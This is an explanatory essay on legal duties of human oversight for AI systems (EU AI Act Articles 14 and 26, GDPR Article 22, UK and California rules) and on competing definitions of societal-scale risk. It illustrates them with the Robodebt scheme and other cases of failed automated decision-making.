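# Human Oversight Requirements for AI and the Argument That AI Poses Societal-Scale Risk

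## What are human oversight and societal-scale risk?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of people assigned by an organisation or a law to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. The overseer may be a loan officer who reviews an automated credit decision, an engineer who monitors a chatbot's error logs, or a regulator who can order a product off the market. Societal-scale risk is the risk that AI harms a society as a whole, or harms so many people that it damages the society's institutions or threatens its survival. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires people to oversee AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and sets separate rules for the most capable models because of the large-scale risks they may pose.

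Human oversight and societal-scale risk do not fit together easily. People usually think of oversight as a person watching what one system does in one place, but harm to a society may come from many systems together, or from one system operating in millions of places at once.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a large set of numbers, learned in training, that turns inputs into outputs. People cannot use a model on its own. According to the European Commission's guidance on the Act, it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Some models do a single job, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task competently, and companies can build it into many different products. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is based on those two features. People in the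 field call the most capable current general-purpose models frontier models.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by acting on software or on the world. The word has no legal definition, but the European Commission finds broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on that environment, for example by sending commands to other programs. Agents typically contain a general-purpose model. The Act has no separate category for them, but its rules for models and systems apply. An overseer can check a chatbot's answer before anybody acts on it, whereas an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anybody looks.

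The developer and the deployer carry most of the legal duties. The developer builds the model or system. The Act calls it the "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer or a hospital does. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

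Two cases illustrate these distinctions. In the first, a bank buys software that scores loan applications. Loan approval is a common example in writing on oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses it alongside predicting students' results and scheduling patients. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Each score concerns one named applicant, and a bank employee can, in principle, open the file and disagree with the score.

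The other case is a general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people use, producing too many outputs for anyone to read one by one. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 Chinese news item from DoNews that draws on Bloomberg. In this case, the developer runs the service itself, other companies build the same model into their own products, and many users are private individuals whom the law does not count as deployers.

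### Human oversight and its three forms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. They may correct an output, halt the system, escalate a case or have the model retrained. Overriding is narrower and means setting aside or reversing a particular output.

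The word "deliberate" excludes more than any other word in this definition. Somebody has to give the overseer the task, the training and a place in the organisation. A journalist who happens to notice that a bank turns down an unusual number of widows may do a lot of good, but she is not an overseer in this sense.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over where the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, such as when the bank's software cannot score an applicant with foreign income. In error detection, the loan officer must notice when a confident score is wrong. In synergy, the officer must overturn the bad scores and keep the good ones, so that officer and software together make better decisions than either would alone.

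The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, defines oversight more narrowly. Its TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight, when a trained operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. It also distinguishes two terms that official documents often conflate. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person's involvement is more than a formality and improves the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. The real-time focus fits the loan officer well, but is a poorer fit for an analyst who compares the bank's approval rates across groups once a month and may see patterns that aren't visible in any single file. Gaube and colleagues count the analyst's work as oversight too, in one of several layers.

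How much the human does, and when, varies widely. An expert group that advised the European Commission on ethics guidelines in 2019 distinguished three arrangements, and most later writing uses its names for them.

- **Human in the loop.** The expert group meant that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it thought in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", as quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*. In current use the term is usually more definite: the system proposes, and a person approves or corrects before anything happens. The Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) explains it this way.
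- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- **Human in command.** A person or body oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. That includes the decision not to use it at all, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the guidelines.

At the bank, an officer who must sign every refusal is in the loop. If refusals go out automatically and the officer can stop them, she is on the loop. The directors who decided to buy the software and could stop using it next year are in command.

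The spatial distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop" is not always clear, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop if no decision results, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts once a person approves just one level below a computer that gives the person limited time to veto. On Baum and Laux's account, these two levels differ in kind, because at the higher one the decision goes ahead without the person's approval unless they veto it.

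Baum and Laux illustrate the test with a self-driving car. A driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes. She is on the loop for the route, which the car alters by itself unless she objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to confirm or object, so she can influence it only by setting its sensitivity beforehand, which they class as an anticipatory form of being on the loop. Whether someone is in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. The bank officer who signs the letter to the applicant is in the loop for the letter, but the software has already set the score before she opens the file. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision.

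Writers disagree about whether people are better protected by a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, or a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign a human in the loop to high and medium risks and a human on the loop to low ones. Baum and Laux reject the implied ranking. They argue that someone in the loop who approves every decision without thinking provides no oversight, while a well-prepared monitor with real power to intervene may protect people more. They also argue that oversight proper is always on the loop, because a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process. This second argument is largely a matter of definition, and they accept that one person can fill both roles. For example, a reviewer, meaning an overseer who checks single outputs, can give a required approval and still be a real check. Their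 practical point, that a human's place in the process is a poor guide to whether she catches problems, holds under either definition.

It is harder to picture anyone being in command of a general-purpose model. OpenAI decides whether to release a model, a company decides whether to build on it, and each user decides whether to open the app, but none of them decides for society as a whole.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

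What an overseer should look for depends on what counts as harm. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, starts from a common definition in legal philosophy, that harm is a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right. Smuha then asks whose interest is set back, using the example of a facial recognition system that performs worse on people of colour.

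When the system leads to wrongful discrimination against a particular person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these injuries to all the people of colour whom the system treats this way, even if they are strangers to one another. The biased system also causes societal harm because it damages the interest that people of any colour, including those it never scans, share in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha holds that this societal harm goes beyond the sum of the individual harms.

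Her other examples concern democracy and the rule of law. Targeted political manipulation affects even voters who never saw the messages, because they have to live with the election result. When officials rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot assess, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions, which matters even to citizens whose own cases went well.

Societal harm may not be separate from harm to individuals, since an interest in living among equals is still an interest that individual people have. Even then, the people with something at stake far outnumber those the system judged. If the bank's software marks down applicants from a minority, the rejected applicants can complain. Everyone else has also lost something but has no refusal to contest, and Smuha attributes several legal obstacles to that gap.

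### Societal-scale harm and systemic risk

*TASRA*, a paper by the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), defines societal-scale harm as harm that occurs on the scale of an entire society. Harm to individuals and groups also qualifies if it is "sufficiently widespread", but they give no figure for how widespread it must be. The paper sorts societal-scale harms into six types according to who is accountable for them.

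The AI Act defines "systemic risk" by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on one another's products. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* that economists typically use the term for the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, whereas the Act uses it for large-scale threats to society in general.

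The three definitions differ even on ordinary cases. Suppose one bank's loan-scoring software discriminates against a minority. Smuha would already count this as societal harm because equality is at stake. Critch and Russell would count it as societal-scale only if it harmed enough people, for example because most banks had bought the same software. Under the Act, it is not a systemic risk however many banks use the software, because a loan-scoring tool is not a general-purpose model. The Act instead treats the tool as a high-risk system, its category for listed uses that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

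Suppose a popular assistant gives tens of millions of people bad medical advice. Critch and Russell could call this societal-scale simply because of the number of people affected. Smuha would call it collective harm, unless it also damaged something society holds in common, such as trust in public health. The Act's definition of systemic risk depends largely on whether the danger is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the same advice from a weaker but equally popular model could fall outside it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a model can carry systemic risk before it has hurt anybody.

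All of these terms are broad. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, damage to democracy, and AI systems that act against human interests and that no one can control. They recorded the risks the literature describes without judging how plausible they are. "Societal-scale" risks likewise range from the erosion of equality before the law to human extinction.

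The best-known use of the term "societal-scale risk" concerns the most extreme case, human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the gravest risks and to show how many experts shared it. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* observed at the time that the statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction.

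The word "other" in the statement makes extinction one societal-scale risk among several, including some that leave survivors, such as pandemics and most imaginable wars. Critch and Russell link less extreme harms to extinction by describing racism, misinformation and election interference as factors that weaken humanity's ability to function and survive. But the link is loose. A person can sign the statement without having any opinion on credit scoring, and proof that a bank's software is biased does very little to support a forecast of extinction.

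## Why should the law require human oversight?

A bank can put a loan officer in charge of its scoring software without any law telling it to. The case for a legal duty therefore has to show why companies and public agencies should not decide for themselves how much oversight to provide. Five arguments try to do so:

1. People catch errors that machines make.
2. Someone must answer for the decision.
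3. Everyone has a claim to a hearing by another person.
4. The deployer saves money by automating while others bear the errors, so competition removes checks that no law requires.
5. Nobody knows in advance how a system will fail, so the power to stop it is worth keeping.

All five bear on Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that sent unlawful demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people.

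### The Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an automated programme, begun in 2015, to recover welfare benefits from people the government suspected of under-reporting their wages. A public inquiry into how it came about, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which is reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

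The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply exact pay details. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

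Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not respond, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The software would record A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the government would demand that she repay the benefits she would have lost at that income.

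The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

Officials planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years and expected them to save A$1.1 billion. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously checked in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had processed. Over the life of the scheme, 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase,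 as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", as a lawyer remarks in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It followed fixed rules simple enough to fit on a page. That makes it a conservative test of the need for AI oversight, because a fault in a model trained on data is usually harder to find than a mistake in simple arithmetic.

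### Catching errors

A person can catch a machine's error when she has, or can get, information the machine lacks. An officer who phoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had worked for only half the year.

But putting a person into the process does not guarantee this. In 2015 the department ran a version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases manually. When a recipient did not respond, staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt, so the fault remained. A reviewer may also accept a wrong output because she trusts the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have measured in experiments.

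The old procedure avoided the first problem because officers had to collect evidence from outside the system before they could raise a debt. Robodebt thus supports the argument that human oversight catches errors, but only when reviewers have their own sources of information and the authority to act on them. Merely requiring someone to approve each debt would probably have changed little.

### Someone to answer for the decision

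Nobody can discipline software, cross-examine it or vote it out of office. If no human made a harmful decision, every official the injured person approaches may blame the computer. Requiring a human overseer is meant to prevent this.

A law requiring human oversight could place the blame on someone who had little power over the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation.

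One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, but Elish points to conditions they had not created. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it handed over control as designed, so the pilots were the only component that could have failed.

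Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and she does not find that the public always blames the human operator for a system's failure. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

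A newer criticism concerns the period before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title, modelled on "greenwashing", to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe, without showing what the human does. The paper argues that the law creates an incentive for this. Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a deployer may add a nominal human in the hope of escaping them. European regulators' guidance tries to close this gap by requiring the person to review the decision and weigh other factors, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the person does so.

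Both criticisms are strong objections to a law that makes the person at the screen responsible, but much weaker ones to a law that keeps the developer and deployer responsible and requires them to give the overseer time, information and authority. Robodebt offers some support for placing responsibility higher up. No officer had decided the individual debts, so investigators turned to the people who had designed and defended the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while that department was helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, and it referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.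 Australia was able to identify accountable people even though no reviewer had signed off on the debts, but doing so took eleven years from the first of these acts.

### A hearing by another person

There are two arguments for giving people a human hearing. The practical one is that people know things about their own cases that no database contains. The other is that being heard by a fellow human matters even if it does not change the outcome. The GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects, and some lawyers want a general right to a human decision.

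In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), an American law professor, looks for a principle that could justify a right to a human decision and finds none. He concentrates on decisions the state makes in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail. People design and train every automated system that makes these decisions, so a right to some human involvement would require nothing new. The right would add something only if it required a person to look at the case after the machine has classified it.

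Huq doubts that such a review protects dignity. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to explain her troubles to a hurried official who may dislike her than to deal with an impersonal machine. The official's reasoning may also be just as opaque as the machine's. Huq suspects that people want a human partly out of habit, and *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on the article in The Regulatory Review, likewise suggests that public preferences may change.

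Huq answers the practical version at greater length, using the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that people whose cases were decided correctly could also use a right of appeal. Whether someone appeals would probably depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case, and officials cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. When they wrongly reverse a correct refusal, they harm someone else, such as a needier applicant for the same limited funds. He argues that if the system lacks a relevant fact, the agency should correct its data for everyone instead of hearing the few who complain. Huq therefore suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits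 and enforceable in court, but he accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral component.

Critics of this position have at least two replies. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems, and Huq's case for audits doesn't rule out having both. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) rejects the premise that flawed human judgement is a reason to hand decisions to machines, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Shany (2023) also observes that new human rights have in practice rested on moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support, so Huq may be asking for a firmer justification than established rights ever had.

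Robodebt offers evidence for both sides. Recipients knew when they had worked, which was the information the system lacked. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. A hearing would have helped anyone who got one. In the 2015 pilots, however, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so a right that depends on people coming forward could have missed most of them. The lawyer who said that Robodebt was not AI summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The inquiry's formal recommendations on automated decisions are closer to Kaminski and Urban's combination. It recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit such systems, but did not recommend that an official decide every case.

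Technology is also changing the practical version of the argument. Nevada has planned software that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, for a human referee to sign or revise, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public-law blog. As software gets better at taking in whatever a claimant says, the case for a human hearing has to rest more on the value of being heard by a person.

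### Savings for the deployer, errors for others

The fourth argument is the only one that directly explains why deployers will not provide enough oversight voluntarily. Suppose it costs a bank $20 to have an officer review a refusal, and one review in a hundred prevents a wrongful refusal that would have cost the applicant $5,000. Each review then prevents an average loss of $50, well over its cost. But if the bank bears only a tenth of the applicant's loss, through complaints and lost business, each review saves the bank only $5, so it will stop paying for them. A bank that keeps reviewing refusals out of conscience will spend $20 more per refusal than rivals that don't.

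The first half of this argument fits Robodebt closely. Minimising contact with staff was vital to the savings officials had promised, while recipients took out loans and drew down their pensions to pay debts they did not owe. The second half does not fit, because a government department has no competitors. Pressure to save money was enough by itself to make the department limit contact with staff.

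The pressure remains even when a human stays in the process. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the software's draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. A law that required only a human signature would not change this arrangement.

Liability alone is a weak safeguard against errors that victims cannot see, which is a good reason for the law to require checks. An economist might argue instead that the law should make deployers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose the cheapest way to avoid it, human or otherwise. That works when victims know that they have suffered an error and can prove it, but Robodebt's recipients could not see how the department had calculated their debts. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the responsible minister gave the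 inquiry's figure for the Commonwealth's total costs as A$971 million. Taxpayers paid those costs, which came years too late to influence the officials who designed the scheme. The case for compulsory checks does not settle whether a human reviewer or an independent audit is the better check.

### The power to stop

Being able to switch off a system is valuable when nobody can be sure how it will behave, and that value can be roughly calculated. Suppose a new system is due to run for four years and has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would do A$10 million of damage a month. If someone can notice the flaw and stop the system after one year, that prevents 36 months of damage, or A$360 million. Given the 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the power to stop the system is worth A$18 million on the day it starts, less the cost of monitoring and false alarms, and this value falls with each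 month the overseer delays.

Hesitation was very damaging in Robodebt. The inquiry judged that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme. Not every review produced a wrongful debt, but the proportion gives an idea of how much harm an early stop would have prevented.

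The objection is that the power to stop the scheme existed all along. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with its rollout. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the system complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. The people who could stop the scheme wanted its savings, and the Ombudsman did not have the facts.

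The power to stop the system, and a right to the relevant information, should go to somebody who does not profit from it. The inquiry took a step toward this when it recommended that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Huq rightly notes that a political system can build in the ability to correct itself at points other than the individual decision. This fits the argument, because stopping a system is a job for a human in charge of all of it rather than for someone who reviews single files.

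### Cost and human interference

The first of two objections to the duty as a whole is its cost. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that each additional safeguard uses up limited resources and that at some point the expense outweighs the benefit. If each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices had received the three hours that a Nevada ruling takes, the department would have needed 1,500 people working 40-hour weeks.

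Robodebt also suggests how to keep human review affordable. The inquiry thought that the 20,000 files officers had been checking each year probably contained most of the overpaid money. The department could afford human review when it focused on those files, and the savings promised from hundreds of thousands of extra reviews were largely imaginary. Legislators can likewise limit an oversight duty to decisions with serious consequences, or let overseers check samples.

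The other objection is that people make a good machine worse. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-scoring tool made its predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq also treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Wilson and colleagues, who are skeptical of automation, cite a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which similarly found that where the AI outperformed people, combining the two lowered performance.

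This is strong evidence against letting reviewers freely override an accurate tool. It has little bearing on whether to audit or withdraw the tool, and Huq himself favours audits. Somebody also has to establish that the tool is more accurate, and the people who depend on it may not report its accuracy reliably. According to the inquiry, one minister defended Robodebt's debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

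### Which arguments depend on good reviewers

The argument that people catch errors depends entirely on how accurate reviewers are. If they miss most mistakes, or introduce more than they remove, it does not support a duty to review. The practical case for a hearing depends on accuracy almost as much, because an official who cannot tell a true account from a false one adds little. The belief that being heard matters in itself requires less accuracy, but the official must still listen and be able to change the result.

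Accountability does not require good reviewers, because a director can answer for a system without reviewing individual cases. The power to stop a system does not require them either, but it does require someone who watches for patterns and is willing to act on them. The argument that the law should require oversight because deployers save money by skipping it applies to any effective check they would otherwise drop. If human review of individual decisions turns out to work badly, that argument supports compulsory audits instead.

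## What must a human be able to do under current law?

Suppose a bank's software scores a loan application as too risky, and a loan officer reads only the score before clicking "confirm" ten seconds later. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that a person approved the refusal. Whether the bank has met its legal duties depends on where the applicant lives, the type of decision and, in the EU, the year the decision is made.

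The main laws on human oversight of single decisions cover different ground and start at different times:

| Law | Decisions covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 2018 |
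| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | As in the EU, with looser limits | In force |
| California privacy rules | Lending, hiring, housing, education and health care | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | As in California's privacy rules, plus insurance and public benefits | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

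### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a design rule. The developer of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and must supply it in a form that lets the assigned overseers do five things. The Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended up to 27 July 2026, qualifies all five with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can provide less where the risks are smaller.

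The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. For example, a loan officer might need to know that the model's scores are less reliable for freelancers because the developer trained it mostly on salaried borrowers. Someone at the bank must also be able to see if refusals double one day, which no officer would notice from her own files.

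Human overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act emphasizes this duty for systems that recommend a decision to a person, as the loan software does. The duty is an odd one for a developer, who can warn the loan officer about the bias but cannot make her resist it. A clear warning and a training module could satisfy the literal wording even if officers went on accepting every score.

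Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might mean a loan applicant has a 62 per cent chance of repaying, or it might mean she ranks above 62 per cent of applicants. A loan officer who confuses the two may reject people who are likely to repay.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. It does not limit how difficult this may be. If the software lets her confirm an output with one click but requires a written justification to override it, she still has the power the article describes. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively", as the article's first paragraph requires. No court has had to decide the point, because the duty does not apply yet.

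Lastly, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. For loan software, a safe state would be one in which waiting applications go to staff instead of being refused. The article does not require the bank to give every loan officer this power, and it would make more sense to give it to whoever monitors the refusal rate.

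Article 14 concerns what the officer is able to do. The developer meets its requirements if the software gives her the information, the warning and the override, even if she clicks "confirm" after ten seconds without using them.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 requires people to check the results of one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

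A second check helps most when the two people make unrelated mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But two people who study the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistakes, and a second checker who can see that the first clicked "confirm" may add almost nothing. The word "separately" is the only protection against this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two ten-second checks would produce the same log entries as two careful comparisons, unless the logs also show how long each person took.

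The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law treats a double check as disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a legislature that uses the exception removes the second check where a mistake may do the most damage.

### Who staffs the oversight, and from when

Article 26 separately requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must also follow the developer's instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. The article lets the bank organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for reviewing a file.

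Even so, a bank whose officers routinely confirm refusals in ten seconds is more likely to breach Article 26 than its software supplier is to breach Article 14. If the bank gives each officer 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each, and the bank would struggle to show that it supports her properly. If she has half an hour per file but confirms a refusal after ten seconds out of boredom, the bank has a better defence, at least until its own records show that she does this every time.

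None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring from 2 August 2026, and older guides and some news reports still give that date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the bank's software. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which concerns products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. Until December 2027, an EU applicant who objects to a ten-second review has to rely mainly on data protection law.

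### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

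The bank will want to argue that its officer's click means the refusal was not "solely" automated, a loophole that Wilson and colleagues criticise. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on California's new employment law, reports that in 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner named this use of humans as rubber stamps "quasi-automation".

Under the European regulators' guidance, the officer's ten-second click does not count as human involvement because the officer weighed nothing besides the score, so the bank has made an automated decision. The refusal can still be lawful, but the bank needs one of the three exceptions and, in most cases, must offer the applicant a human review if she asks for one.

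The officer's click may be irrelevant if the score comes from outside the bank. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit bureau itself makes the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on its score, as an officer who looks only at the score does.

California's privacy regulator has written a similar threshold with a more precise definition. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the state's new rules apply only if a system replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

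- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who confirms a rejection after ten seconds may well meet the first and last conditions, but she fails the middle one because she has analysed nothing. The employer then has to tell applicants about the system in advance and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The opt-out and appeal duties have exceptions, including one for some hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about US$28 million in annual revenue.

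### "Meaningful" involvement in UK law

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new law lets companies use such decisions more freely, except when the decisions rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. Companies must inform people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention on request.

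Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which the statute only partly defines. It requires companies to consider how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) produced the decision, and it lets ministers add detail through regulations. In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

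Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The loan officer, for example, might be well trained and independent-minded but still click "confirm" because 40 files are waiting.

Under the committee's standard, the ten-second click is not meaningful involvement, so the bank would owe the applicant the safeguards for automated decisions. Even an officer who spends an hour on the file may find the standard hard to meet if she sees the score first, because it could influence her view. But the committee's conclusions do not bind companies or courts, and its wider proposals, including an AI bill and an independent oversight body, are recommendations to the government.

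### Corroboration before dismissal in California

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, goes further by requiring human work before an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee. It does not cover loan applicants or job candidates.

According to SmarterArticles, an Amazon lawyer told the US labour relations board in 2018 that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. At its Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people, about 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year.

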